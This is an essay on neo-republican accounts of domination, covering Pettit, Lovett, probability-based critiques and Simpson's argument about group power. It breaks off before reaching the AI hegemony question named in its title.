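# Degrees of domination in neo-republican theory, and whether AI hegemony would cross a threshold

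## What do neo-republicans mean by domination?

Neo-republicans are political philosophers who hold that a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if they never do. They call this condition domination and define freedom as its absence, which they call freedom as non-domination. The name refers to the Roman republic. Neo-republicans take the idea from Roman writers such as Cicero and trace it through Machiavelli to the revolutionaries of seventeenth-century England and eighteenth-century America and France.

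The historian Quentin Skinner did much to recover this tradition, most compactly in *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998). The philosopher Philip Pettit turned it into a systematic theory in *Republicanism* (1997) and reworked it in *On the People's Terms* (2012). Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), and Cécile Laborde, in *Critical Republicanism* (2008), developed their own versions. Most of the others either adopt Pettit's version or argue with it.

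### Interference and arbitrary power

The Romans used *dominatio* for the hold that a master, the *dominus*, had over a slave. They contrasted the slave with the *liber*, the free person, who had the law's protection to choose as he wished across a standard range of matters, whatever others wanted. A slave might have an easy life, but only his master's wishes protected it, so the Romans counted him unfree however much latitude his master allowed. Pettit (2026) builds his definitions in *Domination and Subordination* from this contrast.

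A choice, for Pettit, is a set of options that are up to the person choosing. Another agent interferes when it intentionally removes an option, replaces it with a different one or misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. Suppose Clara wants to ride her bicycle, an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) entry. A neighbour who crushes the bicycle removes the option. If he slashes a tyre, he replaces it with the worse option of riding after a repair. If he persuades her that only idiots cycle, he misrepresents it. A fine for cycling also replaces the option, because Clara can still cycle but has to pay. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, points out that a reward she can turn down does not interfere in this way, because it adds an option and leaves the others unchanged.

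Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer dispute this definition because they hold that only the removal of an option takes freedom away, while Philippe Van Parijs objects that an agent can interfere without knowing it. Pettit rejects both views. On his account, neither a storm nor a new technology that makes a worker's skills worthless interferes with anyone. He still cares about such losses because they can destroy a person's capacity to choose and leave her at the mercy of whoever offers help.

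Domination requires only the power to interfere, but that power must be arbitrary. Neo-republicans call a power arbitrary when its holder can use it at will, with nothing to check him, whether or not his decisions are capricious or unreasonable, as the word usually implies. A wise and fair-minded despot has arbitrary power, and so does a perfectly predictable one. Pettit therefore distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, which is a matter of missing checks, from a power of arbitrary interference, which sounds like a judgment of how the holder behaves. Because only the missing checks count, an observer can tell whether one person dominates another without first settling what justice requires.

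In Pettit's 1997 definition, as Wood sets it out in *Republican International Relations*, power over someone's choices was arbitrary if nothing forced it to track that person's interests. Some readers thought this built a moral judgement into the definition, and Pettit now prefers to speak of uncontrolled power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry treats the new word as a clarification, not a change of mind. Neo-republicans still disagree about who or what must control the power. Lovett thinks it is enough if effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it. Pettit wants the people subject to the power to control it themselves, directly or indirectly.

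In Pettit's example, an employer can dismiss a worker for speaking out for or against the government. At election time he happens to let her say what she likes. She speaks without interference, but only by his permission, and had he felt differently she would have lost her job. She is still dominated, because domination means being subject to another agent's arbitrary power of interference, whether or not the agent uses it. The worker need not know about the power or mind it. Someone who finds out years later that an employer could have ruined her at any moment learns that she was less free than she thought. The dominator, however, must know about the power, since Pettit holds that an agent unaware of having the means to interfere does not really have the power to do so.

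### Why a kind master still dominates

The example that has done most to persuade people of this view is the slave with a kind master. Isaiah Berlin's lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" made famous the rival view that a person is free, in the negative sense, to the extent that nobody interferes with her. On this view, a slave whose kind master leaves him alone has a fair amount of freedom. He is freer than a slave with a cruel master, and he becomes freer still as he learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. Many people find these conclusions hard to accept. The slave is better off with a kind master, but it is odd to call him freer when the master may still whip him on a whim. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

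Berlin had already raised a similar objection to Hobbes, who thought that a man is free if nothing stops him from doing what he wants. Berlin replied that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. He concluded that freedom requires all the doors to be open, including those a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but can shut any of them as he pleases, so whoever walks through does so because he lets her. Pettit calls this standby control. The slave who avoids the whip by charming his master is in much the same position as the contented prisoner, because neither has changed the power that someone else has over him.

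In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald is fond of his wife Nora and indulges her, but law and culture give him power over her. Pettit uses the couple to distinguish his view from that of Niko Kolodny, whose *The Pecking Order* (2023) offers an ideal of not being anyone's inferior in place of non-domination. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, Nora's problem would be over if Torvald were wholly well disposed and took no satisfaction in his power. A neo-republican has to say that it would not be over until the law changed.

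There are at least two objections to the example of the kind master. One, which goes back to William Paley in 1785, is that neo-republicans may only be asking for security against interference, in obscure terms. Pettit replies that an exceptionally sweet-tempered master may provide that security but is still a master. The two views also recommend different remedies. If only the expected amount of interference matters, improving the master's character is as good a remedy as any, and books of advice to princes once had that purpose. Neo-republicans would instead reduce the master's power or the slave's dependence on it.

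Jonah Goldwater argues instead that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do contain interference, so a follower of Berlin can explain them. This has some force against the slave example. Even a slave with the gentlest of masters faces a standing threat of recapture if he leaves, and Pettit's own definition counts a credible threat as interference. The employer is a better test, because he may never threaten anyone. If he has made no threat and would not interfere, it is hard to find the interference, yet the worker still depends on his staying that way.

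### Why some interference does not dominate

Interference can also occur without domination. The classic example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering his ship onto their rocks. He had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore whatever he said until they had passed the Sirens. The ropes took away nearly all his options, but the sailors did not dominate him, because they were carrying out his orders and had no power over him beyond what he had given them.

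The case is slightly untidy, because once the singing starts Ulysses begs the sailors to release him and they refuse, overriding what he wants at that moment. In Pettit's neater example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he remains answerable to her because she can give notice whenever she likes, so he cannot keep the key against her considered wishes.

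Jeremy Bentham held that every coercive law takes away some liberty, which is true if freedom is the absence of interference. Neo-republicans ask instead who controls the law. Imperial rulers might be able to do as they like with a colony but seldom interfere. If the colonists revolt and govern themselves, their new government may pass more laws than the old one did. By Berlin's measure they would then be less free, but neo-republicans would say they are freer, since nobody outside can now impose on them at will. Joseph Priestley said of the lightly taxed American colonies that a power able to take one penny from them could take their last.

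Goldwater objects here too. He argues that when a regulation seems to leave people free, this is because it protects them from interference worse than its own, which is an explanation Berlin could also give. This works well for laws against assault but less well for the colony, where the new government may interfere more on balance. Neo-republicans also can't ignore interference entirely. Few people would want to live in a community that regulated its members' lives down to the smallest detail, even if the members always knew and controlled the rules. Most neo-republicans accept that something is lost through this kind of interference, though they disagree about whether it is a lesser loss of freedom or the loss of some other good.

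### From a dominated choice to a dominated person

The definitions so far apply to single choices, which makes them very broad. A stranger who can reach the last seat in a café before you has, strictly speaking, an unchecked power over one of your choices. Pettit grants that domination in any choice may be pro tanto bad, meaning bad to some extent, though other considerations may outweigh it. But nobody thinks the stranger has made you anything like a slave. The republican tradition condemned the domination of a person, so Pettit needs a way to get from the domination of a choice to the domination of a person.

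He uses the idea of basic liberties, which are the important choices that all members of a society can exercise at the same time and that its law should secure equally for each of them. His examples include speaking one's mind, associating with others, moving house, owning and trading property, and changing jobs. A free person has adequate protection against other people's power in these choices, and as much protection as everyone else. Unchecked power over someone's basic liberties is therefore domination of the person, but unchecked power over their choice of café seat is not.

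For Pettit, a choice must meet two conditions to count as a basic liberty. First, everyone must be able to exercise it together. Taking whatever one wants fails this condition, as does driving on whichever side of the road one likes, but travelling under shared traffic rules meets it. Second, the choice must keep its point when many people make it. If everybody at a meeting speaks whenever they like, nobody gains anything by speaking, so the liberty that a society can secure is the liberty to speak in turn. Law and custom therefore help to create the basic liberties as well as protect them, and the list varies with culture and technology, so a Roman citizen's would look strange today.

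Pettit follows the Romans in treating freedom as a status that citizens share. He therefore avoids saying that a person is free in proportion to the number of undominated choices she has, which would make freedom a quantity that some have more of than others. On his account, a rich woman who travels by private plane and a poor one who takes the bus can be equally free persons, provided the law protects the travel of both to the same adequate degree. Even an imprisoned convict may keep this status if the law still protects him as it protects others. Pettit's test of adequacy is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

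### Private and public domination

Domination can come from private parties, whose power the Romans called *dominium*, or from government, whose power they called *imperium*. Husbands, employers, prison guards and large companies can exercise private domination. Pettit's remedy for it is mainly law, including criminal law and the rights to divorce, form a union and sue, together with enough welfare provision that nobody has to accept a master in order to eat. He compares such laws to antibodies in the blood, which make a person immune simply by being there.

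Some theorists object that the economic system itself dominates people. They argue that a worker who can earn a living only by working for some boss is unfree even before a particular boss hires her, so her domination must come from the system. Pettit and Lovett reply that only agents dominate, and that poverty, prejudice and bad laws matter because they put some people in a position to dominate others.

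A state strong enough to protect people from one another is strong enough to dominate them itself. Pettit describes three powers that would let it do so: keeping people inside its borders by force, singling out individuals and treating them as it pleased, and imposing whatever laws it wanted, even if it treated everyone alike. He does not think that a state dominates people merely because they have to live under one, since nobody set up the system of states that makes this unavoidable. Whether a state dominates its citizens depends on whether they share control of what it does, as Andrea controls what Bob does with the key.

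Nearly everyone lives under some power that nobody fully checks, such as that of an employer, an official or a government. If that were enough to make a person unfree, domination would be too common to be grounds for complaint, so neo-republicans have to say how much unchecked power counts as domination.

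## In what ways can domination be greater or smaller?

Most writers on domination agree that it comes in degrees. Slavery is the clearest case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination notes that someone can be dominated even if nobody has total power over her. A worker whose boss can dismiss her on a whim is more dominated than one whose boss needs a reason, and much less dominated than a slave. It is harder to say what makes one case worse than another, and whether the differences can be combined into a single measure.

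### Intensity and extent

In *Republicanism*, Pettit writes that one person has dominating power over another "to the extent that" he has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make (quoted in Dorothea Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?*). By this definition, domination can vary in three ways: the capacity can be greater or smaller, the basis more or less arbitrary, and the choices many or few.

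Pettit distinguishes the intensity of domination from its extent. Intensity is how strong the power over a choice is. It increases when the power is more arbitrary, when its holder can use it more easily, and when the holder could interfere more severely. Extent is how many choices the power covers.

Domination can vary in intensity and in extent. Suppose an employer can dismiss a worker for her political opinions. If a tribunal can overturn the dismissal, his power is less arbitrary. If he would have to pay her a year's wages, he can still dismiss her on a whim, but it would cost him more. If the worst he can do is move her to a duller job, the interference is less severe. Any of these changes lowers the intensity of his power over her speech. If he also owns her house and can evict her because of the friends she invites, his power has a greater extent, since it reaches her choice of company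 as well.

The components of intensity don't always increase together. A gangster who fears the police can do terrible things to a shopkeeper, but only at great risk to himself, while an official who can hold up the shopkeeper's licence can do only modest harm but runs no risk. Even where both have power over the same choice, it isn't obvious whose power is more intense.

Since 1997, Pettit has focused most on the ease of interference. He wrote in *The Determinacy of Republican Policy* (2006) that the ability to interfere varies with the difficulties and losses the interferer would face. So anything that makes interference harder reduces domination, whatever the would-be interferer wants. People could reduce each other's power by protecting themselves or acquiring the means to retaliate, but Pettit expects the resulting arms race to waste a lot of effort. He thinks a state that does not itself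 dominate can usually do the job with less effort, by protecting important choices and penalising those who interfere with them.

In 2024 Pettit gave a longer list of the ways in which domination of a single choice can vary. The power may last or may depend on a passing opportunity. Its holder may or may not use it. He may be able to remove an option, attach a heavier or lighter penalty to it, or only misrepresent it. The hurdles he faces may differ in number and kind. Finally, his ability to interfere may vary with how agreeable he finds intrusion. This last item is surprising because Pettit denies that a master's good nature makes his slave free. The two claims are consistent, because a slave can be somewhat less dominated and still not free, but the item makes the degree of domination depend partly on the master's character. The main dispute in the next section is how far a low probability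 of interference should lessen domination.

Neo-republicans also disagree about whether brief power over someone counts as domination. A mugger who catches someone in an empty street has unchecked power over her for perhaps two minutes. Pettit counts this as domination, though he contrasts it with the kind that rests on a lasting inequality, such as poverty or a sexist law. Gädeke thinks the case shows a flaw in Pettit's definition. If a mere capacity to interfere is enough, domination is nearly everywhere, and if only the actual mugging counts, his view is no longer distinct from Berlin's. She holds that one person's power over another is domination only where a society's norms and institutions support it. Duration is therefore another dimension of domination for Pettit, but Gädeke would not count the mugger's power as domination however long it lasted.

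### What compromises freedom and what conditions it

People can also have less freedom without anyone dominating them more. Poverty or illness can leave a woman unable to travel, and a fair speed limit also removes an option. In *Republicanism*, Pettit said that domination compromises freedom, whereas poverty, illness and non-arbitrary law only condition it. *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple* (Pettit 2002) repeats this point about a system of law that counters domination: "it does not compromise freedom, as we put it, but it does condition it". Pettit calls someone unfree if another agent dominates her, and non-free if only a conditioning factor holds her back. A convict under a fair legal system is therefore non-free to travel, but not unfree.

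There are therefore two ways to increase freedom as non-domination. One is to reduce other people's unchecked power, and the other is to give people more choices that aren't subject to anyone's unchecked power, or to make those choices easier. A new bus service might do the second without changing anyone's power over anyone else.

Pettit's 2002 article responds to Skinner, who thought that republicans were equally opposed to domination and interference. They agree that it is best to have neither and worst to have both. They disagree about cases with only one, such as a kind master who never uses his power, or a fair law that interferes without dominating. As Pettit reconstructs his view, Skinner considers these equally bad. Pettit thinks the kind master is worse, and that this ranking fits the old republican writers, who condemned gentle masters as firmly as cruel ones and praised the rule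 of law.

Pettit also has an argument that does not rely on history. A fair law and a master may both restrict what someone can do, but a master also leaves her unsure where she stands, because all her plans depend on his will. She loses standing in other people's eyes too, since they know that she cannot speak her mind without risking his favour. If Skinner replies that restriction of choice is the evil that matters, Pettit argues, he has no reason to leave out poverty and illness, which restrict choice just as surely.

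Pettit's ranking seems right when two cases are otherwise alike, but it is not much help when the amounts differ, because it leaves open how much of the lesser loss of freedom outweighs a little of the worse one. For example, few people would rather spend ten years in prison under a fair law than work for an employer who could move them to a worse desk at will.

### Lovett on dependency, imbalance and arbitrariness

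In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, Lovett measures domination across a whole relationship instead of choice by choice. He holds that people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. Domination is greater when they are more dependent, when the power is more unequal, or when it is more arbitrary.

Dependency is how much a person would lose by leaving the relationship. A wife who could legally divorce her husband but would lose her home and her children is highly dependent on the marriage. If the law gives her half the house and a fair hearing on custody, her dependency falls, and so does the domination, even though her husband has the same powers over her while she stays. Imbalance is the difference between the power each party has over the other. A skilled worker whom her firm cannot replace has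 some power over her boss, which narrows the gap. For Lovett, arbitrariness falls as effective rules constrain the stronger party more tightly.

Lovett holds that domination requires all three of dependency, an imbalance of power and arbitrariness, so it would be a mistake to score each one and add up the scores. An employer with enormous, lawless power over his staff would get a high total even if every one of them could leave tomorrow for an identical job. Multiplying the scores gives the result Lovett's account requires, because zero dependency makes the product zero.

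Lovett's account and Pettit's often lead to the same conclusion for different reasons. Pettit's 1997 list does not separately include what a person would lose by leaving, but a worker who can easily find another job loses little by being dismissed, so the interference that her boss could inflict is less severe. Lovett does not treat extent as a separate factor, but on his account an employer who is also a landlord dominates more because the worker has more to lose by leaving and less power relative to the employer.

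Pettit's and Lovett's accounts differ over brief encounters and over equals. It is hard to say what relationship a mugger's victim depends on, so Lovett's account has trouble counting the mugger's power as domination, while Pettit is willing to count it. In a 2018 article on gun control, Andreas Schmidt describes a Wild West in which people have arbitrary power over one another but nobody has more than anyone else, and argues that they dominate one another. By Lovett's measure there is no domination, because there is no imbalance of power. Callum Zavos MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, sides with Lovett. He argues that anyone who finds domination there simply because the power is arbitrary will have to accept a series of unwelcome conclusions.

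Pettit's remarks about retaliation suggest an intermediate answer, on which each gunman dominates the others to a reduced degree. The fear of being shot back at makes each less able to shoot, but it does not remove the ability. Which answer is better depends on what one thinks is wrong with domination. The residents live at one another's mercy, and anyone who objects mainly to that will probably say that domination is present. But none of them has a master, so someone who objects mainly to being another person's inferior will find little to object to beyond the danger.

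### Can control be measured as a probability?

In his 2010 article *A Republican Law of Peoples*, Pettit says that A controls B's choice to the extent that A's presence makes B more likely to choose as A wants. The amount of control is the probability that B chooses as A wants when A is present, minus the probability that B would have done so without A.

Suppose a worker is deciding whether to join a march that her employer dislikes. The probability that she stays at home would be 0.4 without the employer in the background and is 0.9 with him there (the numbers are invented). His control over her choice is the difference, 0.5. He need not have threatened her or even mentioned the march, so the measure can detect power that nobody has used.

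Influence can make a choice more likely without being domination. If a friend points out that the forecast is terrible, a worker may stay at home, but the friend has not dominated her. Pettit therefore has to exclude influence that only gives someone reasons she is free to accept or reject.

The kind master is a harder case for this measure. If all he wants is for his slave to do as she pleases, she is as likely to choose as he wants with him as without him, so the difference between the two probabilities is zero. Similarly, if the worker dislikes marches and would have stayed at home with a probability of 0.95 anyway, the employer can add at most 0.05. Taken literally, the measure implies that there is almost no control in the cases that neo-republicans care about most. To get these cases right, one has to ask what A could bring about if he wanted something different.

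By 2024 Pettit was defining control that way, saying that one agent controls another's choice "to the extent that they can choose at will to hinder" it, whether or not they ever want to. This definition counts the kind master as having control, but it no longer measures control by subtraction. The phrase "to the extent that" still implies that control comes in degrees, but it leaves open how to quantify them.

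### Is a person's freedom a matter of degree?

Pettit's definitions differ in whether they seem to allow for degrees. McBride (2015), in *Freedom as non-domination*, quotes a sentence from *Republicanism* in which one agent dominates another "if and only if" the first has an arbitrary power of interference over the second. This sounds binary, while the wording that Gädeke quotes from Pettit allows for more and less domination. In a 2006 footnote, Pettit said he would rather define freedom as non-domination with "insofar as" or "to the extent that", because "if and only if" does not allow for degrees.

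The wording matters less than the footnote suggests, because an "if and only if" definition can still allow for degrees. A person is in debt if and only if he owes money, but he can owe more or less of it. The more serious question is whether a person, rather than one of her choices, can be more or less free.

In *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, Beaumont (2019) argues that Pettit uses both a binary and a scalar notion of freedom. On the binary notion, for which Beaumont cites pages 74 to 77 of *Republicanism*, a person is either free or dominated, with no status in between. The scalar notion, which Beaumont calls agency-freedom, fits the natural idea that one person can be freer than another. Agency-freedom is greater when more of a person's choices are protected, which Pettit calls breadth, and when the protection is stronger, which he calls depth.

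The two readings are compatible. Agency-freedom varies in breadth and depth, and a person is free if she has enough of both. A later section discusses how much is enough, but Beaumont points out that Pettit sets the threshold no higher than the level that everyone in a society can reach together.

This raises a difficulty about people above the line. A slave owner has more agency-freedom than any citizen of a society without slaves, because he is protected against his slaves and they are not protected against him. When the law frees them, he remains a free person but has less agency-freedom. Pettit would say the law has merely conditioned his freedom. Beaumont thinks John Stuart Mill had the better view. Mill joked about people who might complain that no lover of liberty would stop kings from hanging or guillotining whomever they pleased. On Beaumont's reading, Mill accepted that such a king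 loses a liberty but denied that he had any right to it.

Beaumont seems to be right about the scalar notion. If agency-freedom consists in having one's choices protected, and the slave owner ends up with less protection, then he has less agency-freedom. This is a problem for Pettit only if he thinks total agency-freedom makes someone a free person, but he treats being a free person as a shared status. He adds that the total would be hard to compute because each choice can vary along so many dimensions.

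Pettit can't give up comparisons altogether, however. The first proposition in his 2006 summary of the theory is that republicans should promote or maximise freedom as non-domination, and maximising it requires being able to tell when there is more of it. The status of a free person is also of little use for comparing two people who both lack it. A reformer in a country where most workers are at the mercy of their employers will want to know which law would help them most, even if none of the available laws would make them free persons. He notes that some theorists, including Lovett, have tackled the problem of measurement.

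### A worked illustration

Suppose we could measure the intensity of a power over a single choice as a number between 0 and 1. To use illustrative numbers that no neo-republican has proposed, one agent has power of intensity 0.9 over two of a society's ten basic liberties, and another has power of intensity 0.3 over the other eight. Which agent dominates more?

| | Agent one | Agent two |
|---|---|---|
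| Intensity of power | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Liberties covered | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Sum of intensities | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Sum of squared intensities | 1.62 | 0.72 |

If we multiply intensity by the number of liberties, agent two dominates more, by 2.4 to 1.8. But someone might think that near-total power over a choice is much more than three times as bad as weak power over it. One way to reflect this is to square the intensities before adding them, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.3 becomes 0.09. Agent one then dominates more, by 1.62 to 0.72.

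We could also raise the intensities to a power *p* other than 2 before adding them. The two agents tie when 2 × 0.9^*p* = 8 × 0.3^*p*, which simplifies to 3^*p* = 4, so *p* is about 1.26. Below that value, agent two still ranks as worse, even if *p* is slightly above 1 and so gives strong power more than proportionate weight. Above it, agent one ranks as worse. The definition of domination does not specify a value for *p*.

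Simple addition is not a neutral choice, because it assumes that 0.9 is three times as much domination as 0.3. The factors Pettit lists show at most that one power is stronger than another. If the numbers only represent that order, their squares, 0.81 and 0.09, represent it equally well, and we have no more reason to use the simple sum than the sum of squares.

The sums also give equal weight to all ten liberties. If agent one controls what a person can say and where she can live, and each of these matters one and a half times as much as each of the others, his simple sum rises from 1.8 to 2.7. He then overtakes agent two without any squaring.

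Even the number ten is partly a matter of choice. If we split freedom of speech into freedom to speak about politics, religion and one's employer, whoever controls speech controls three liberties instead of one. Pettit reduces this problem by requiring that a list of basic liberties include only the most general ones, such as communicating what one thinks, and leave out the particular liberties that follow from them. But the list varies between societies, so a count made in one country does not carry over to another.

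Some comparisons hold whatever the value of *p* and the relative importance of the liberties, so long as each liberty counts for something. An agent three with power of intensity 0.9 over all ten liberties would dominate more than agent one, because his power would be just as strong over the two liberties that agent one controls and would also cover the other eight. He would also dominate more than agent two, because his power would be stronger over every liberty that agent two controls and would also cover the remaining two.

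The same reasoning works without numbers. One power involves more domination than another if it is at least as arbitrary, as easy to use and as severe over every choice, and exceeds the other in some respect over at least one. Many practical questions have this form. A law that lets workers appeal against dismissal reduces their domination if it changes nothing else, and so does a law that extends this protection to workers who had none. On Lovett's account, so does a change that makes a relationship easier to leave while its other features stay fixed.

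Without weights, though, one cannot rank a strong power over a few choices against a weak power over many, or a severe power that is risky to use against a mild power that is safe to use. Weights are also needed to judge reforms that reduce one person's power by increasing another's. A government might protect workers by giving inspectors wide discretion to enter homes and workplaces. The workers would have less to fear from their employers and more from the inspectors. To tell whether they were less dominated overall, one would have to decide how much each kind of power counts.

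## If interference is always possible, is everyone dominated to some degree?

If domination comes in degrees, it should be possible for a person not to be dominated at all. Several critics doubt that anyone could be in that position, since a stranger can attack a passer-by on an empty street, a police officer can abuse his office, and any five passengers in a train carriage could probably overpower a sixth. Some of these critics conclude that we should measure how likely interference is, not who has the power to interfere. Others conclude that freedom as non-domination is impossible.

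### Does only the probability of interference matter?

Carter and Kramer defend pure negative freedom, the view that only the removal of an option takes freedom away. They agree that having a master is bad for freedom, but think they can explain why without appealing to domination. *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* (Moen 2023) sets out their explanation. On their view, a person either has a particular freedom or lacks it, but her overall freedom comes in degrees. It depends on how many combinations of actions are open to her and how likely other people are to block them.

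Kramer uses these combinations to answer Pettit's complaint that, on such a view, a slave can gain freedom by charming his master. In Kramer's example, a bully stops Ernest from eating an apple but relents after Ernest fawns on him. Kramer denies that the fawning makes Ernest any freer. Ernest could always have fawned first and eaten the apple later, but he could never eat it without fawning, and he still can't. A slave with a manageable master is in the same position, because he can do very little in combination with speaking his mind.

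Carter concludes that non-domination and pure negative freedom are different concepts but lead to the same judgments about how free people are and how to make them freer. If he is right, non-domination adds nothing useful to a measure of expected non-interference.

Suppose that a slave walks to town, and the probability that his master will stop him is 0.01. A free woman makes the same journey, and the probability that a stranger will assault her and make her turn back is also 0.01. Suppose also that the two interferences would be equally bad. Carter and Kramer could point out that the master's power extends to everything else the slave does, so his overall freedom may be much smaller than hers. But if we consider only the journey, expected non-interference is 0.99 for both of them.

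Neo-republicans think that the slave is less free even on the journey. They can say why by splitting each probability into two parts:

| | Master | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that he wants to interfere | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Probability that he interferes if he wants to | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Probability that he interferes | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The slave is safe because his master rarely wants to interfere, while the woman is safe because street lights, passers-by and the police usually stop people who want to attack her. If the master and a potential attacker both became determined to interfere, the slave's risk would rise from 0.01 to 1, but the woman's would rise only to 0.05. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) similarly describe protecting one person against another as raising the probability that the other will not interfere, whatever he wants.

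So neo-republicans do care about probability, though critics sometimes suppose otherwise. They care about the middle row of the table, while a measure of expected non-interference uses only the bottom one. Pettit's 2024 list includes how agreeable the power-holder finds intrusion, which belongs in the top row and so fits badly with this view.

No police force could reduce the woman's figure in the middle row to zero. Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson start from this fact in "Freedom from Fear" (2007). If freedom required that interference be impossible, nobody would be free, so they think it more sensible to worry about possible interference in proportion to its probability.

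Pettit replied in "Freedom and Probability" (2008) that probability matters when an agent with power over someone does not yet exist but might come into being. Once the agent exists, he argues, probability is the wrong thing to ask about, because the person depends on the agent's will however unlikely the agent is to use that power.

Neo-republicans such as Pettit and Skinner say the aim is to leave nobody able to interfere with impunity, not to make interference impossible. Keith Dowding objects that people often get away with breaking the law. Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett, in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (2019), therefore separate two versions of the theory. Strong republicanism requires perfect enforcement, which they accept is generally impossible. Moderate republicanism requires only common knowledge that the law generally punishes interferers, so that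 people can deal with one another as if nobody would be willing to interfere and face punishment. This version is feasible because it tolerates some remaining power to interfere.

### Do the two measures rank cases alike?

If neo-republicans accept the moderate version, Carter's claim becomes more plausible. Moen (2020), in *The Republican Dilemma*, argues that the claim holds for Pettit's conception of freedom. The laws that let people look one another in the eye also make others less likely to block their actions. These laws restrict would-be interferers, but they open up far more combinations of action than they close, so someone who cared only about pure negative freedom would want them too.

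Moen thinks a neo-republican could ask for more protection, and so get a theory that differs from Carter's, but only by accepting a trade-off between the scope of freedom and its robustness. Scope is how many kinds of interference count as a loss of freedom, and robustness is how far freedom must hold up when other people's preferences change. Protecting two people against each other means interfering with both, so anyone who wants more robustness must count fewer kinds of interference as a loss of freedom.

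On Christian List's account, a person has republican freedom only if nobody would get away with uncontrolled interference, whatever preferences people might have. That would require protection even if everybody, including the police, wanted to interfere. No arrangement could provide that protection, and Moen concludes that nobody is free to do anything on List's definition.

A society between List's version and Pettit's might have more police and surveillance, and citizens who search for abuses of power instead of merely objecting to those they notice. Moen thinks a state could sustain this only by shaping its citizens' preferences, and would then no longer be neutral between different ways of life. Pettit wants to keep that neutrality, but according to Moen he can do so only by recommending the same institutions as Carter and Kramer.

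This is a good argument about institutions, but it doesn't show that the two measures always rank cases the same way. Kramer himself gives an example where they differ. A gentle giant could overpower everyone who lives near him, but he keeps to himself. Kramer accepts that the giant dominates his neighbours and denies that he makes them less free. Their expected non-interference hardly changes when he moves in, whereas a neo-republican has to say that they have lost some freedom.

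The two views can also recommend different policies, though less often. Suppose that the employers in some town never dismiss anyone without a good reason, and that nobody expects this to change. A law against unfair dismissal would take options away from the employers and add hardly anything to what the workers can expect to do, but a neo-republican would still want it. Carter and Kramer could reply that such towns are rare and that good habits don't last. That is true, and it is why the two views usually support the same laws. Whether the remaining cases matter depends on whether you think the giant's neighbours have lost anything, which more calculation will not settle.

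### Could the people dominate each of their members?

Carter and Kramer would be content if neo-republicans took the probability of interference into account. Simpson's objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) is more damaging. He argues that Pettit's theory contradicts itself, because a people strong enough to restrain its government must also be strong enough to dominate any individual.

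He starts from two of Pettit's beliefs. The first is that only a check from outside the power-holder's own will can remove domination. Even moral conviction is not enough, because someone who believes interference is wrong may still interfere out of weakness or malice. The second is that the people can check the state by being ready to vote against it, protest, disobey and, in the last resort, revolt.

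Simpson concludes that the citizens hold this power to resist jointly, as what he calls a team, even before they have organised anything. He reasons that no single citizen holds it, since nobody can carry out a revolution alone. He also denies that the people are an organised group agent, like a company, which can form consistent judgments and have someone speak for it.

Simpson supports this with Pettit's example of holiday-makers who form a human chain to rescue a swimmer. If someone on the beach shouts "Can we save him?", the right answer is yes, even though nobody has linked arms yet. He also imagines a nuclear launch that requires three officials to turn their keys at the same time. None of them can launch the missiles alone, but it would be odd to deny that the three can do it together.

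Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. Any two of them could overpower him, but one alone could not. In the first version, one master is ready to interfere and the other two are too kind to join her. Each of the kind masters dominates the slave, because he would suffer interference if she changed her mind. In the second version, all three are kind. Simpson argues that they still dominate him, because he has reason to stay on good terms with them and only their goodwill keeps them from interfering.

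Pettit could reply that a dominator must be able to interfere by his own decision, which nobody in the second version can do. Kolodny had proposed a test along these lines, though without endorsing it. It asks whether an agent who wanted to interfere would do so if everyone else's will stayed the same. Simpson answers that by this test nobody can check the government either, because no citizen could do it unless many others had already joined in. He therefore adds a test for groups, which asks whether the members would succeed if they all wanted to interfere by acting together and the wills of everyone outside the group stayed the same. The people pass this test against the government. The three kind masters also pass it against the slave, as does any crowd strong enough to attack one person.

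Simpson presents this as a dilemma in which nobody is free either way. If people who have not organised can have joint power, we are always surrounded by groups that dominate us. If they can't, the people have no power over the state, so the state dominates everyone.

Simpson's most vivid illustration is a young Dalit, a member of the group that the Indian caste system treats as untouchable, who draws water from a well that caste rules forbid him to use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker. But an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to help attack him, and the young man depends on the bystanders' refusal. Now suppose that all the villagers come to reject caste, and he fills his bucket without a thought of danger. Simpson says that by Pettit's standard he is still not free, because only the villagers' beliefs have changed. He concludes that the standard must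 be wrong, and that a free person has to rely partly on other people's civic virtue.

He does not think that equal influence over the group would protect its members in the way that an equal share in controlling the government is supposed to protect citizens. If a gang turns on one of its own members, the victim's equal say does not help him, and he had it only because the others allowed it.

Simpson finds it hardest to answer someone who accepts that groups dominate us but says that the domination is slight. He replies that joint attacks are always possible, easy to carry out and serious in their effects. He adds that people in rich and settled countries underestimate how quickly a crowd can form, because they rarely see it happen.

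This answer is too quick. Simpson calls it a triumph of governance when such attacks are unlikely, and governance works partly by improving people's characters, but also by making it harder for would-be attackers to find each other, agree on a plan and escape punishment. Pettit counts ease of interference as part of the intensity of domination, so by his own measure a well-governed country reduces the domination that crowds exercise. Simpson may be right that this domination never falls to zero, but he has not shown that it is severe everywhere.

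### Lovett and Pettit on groups that could form

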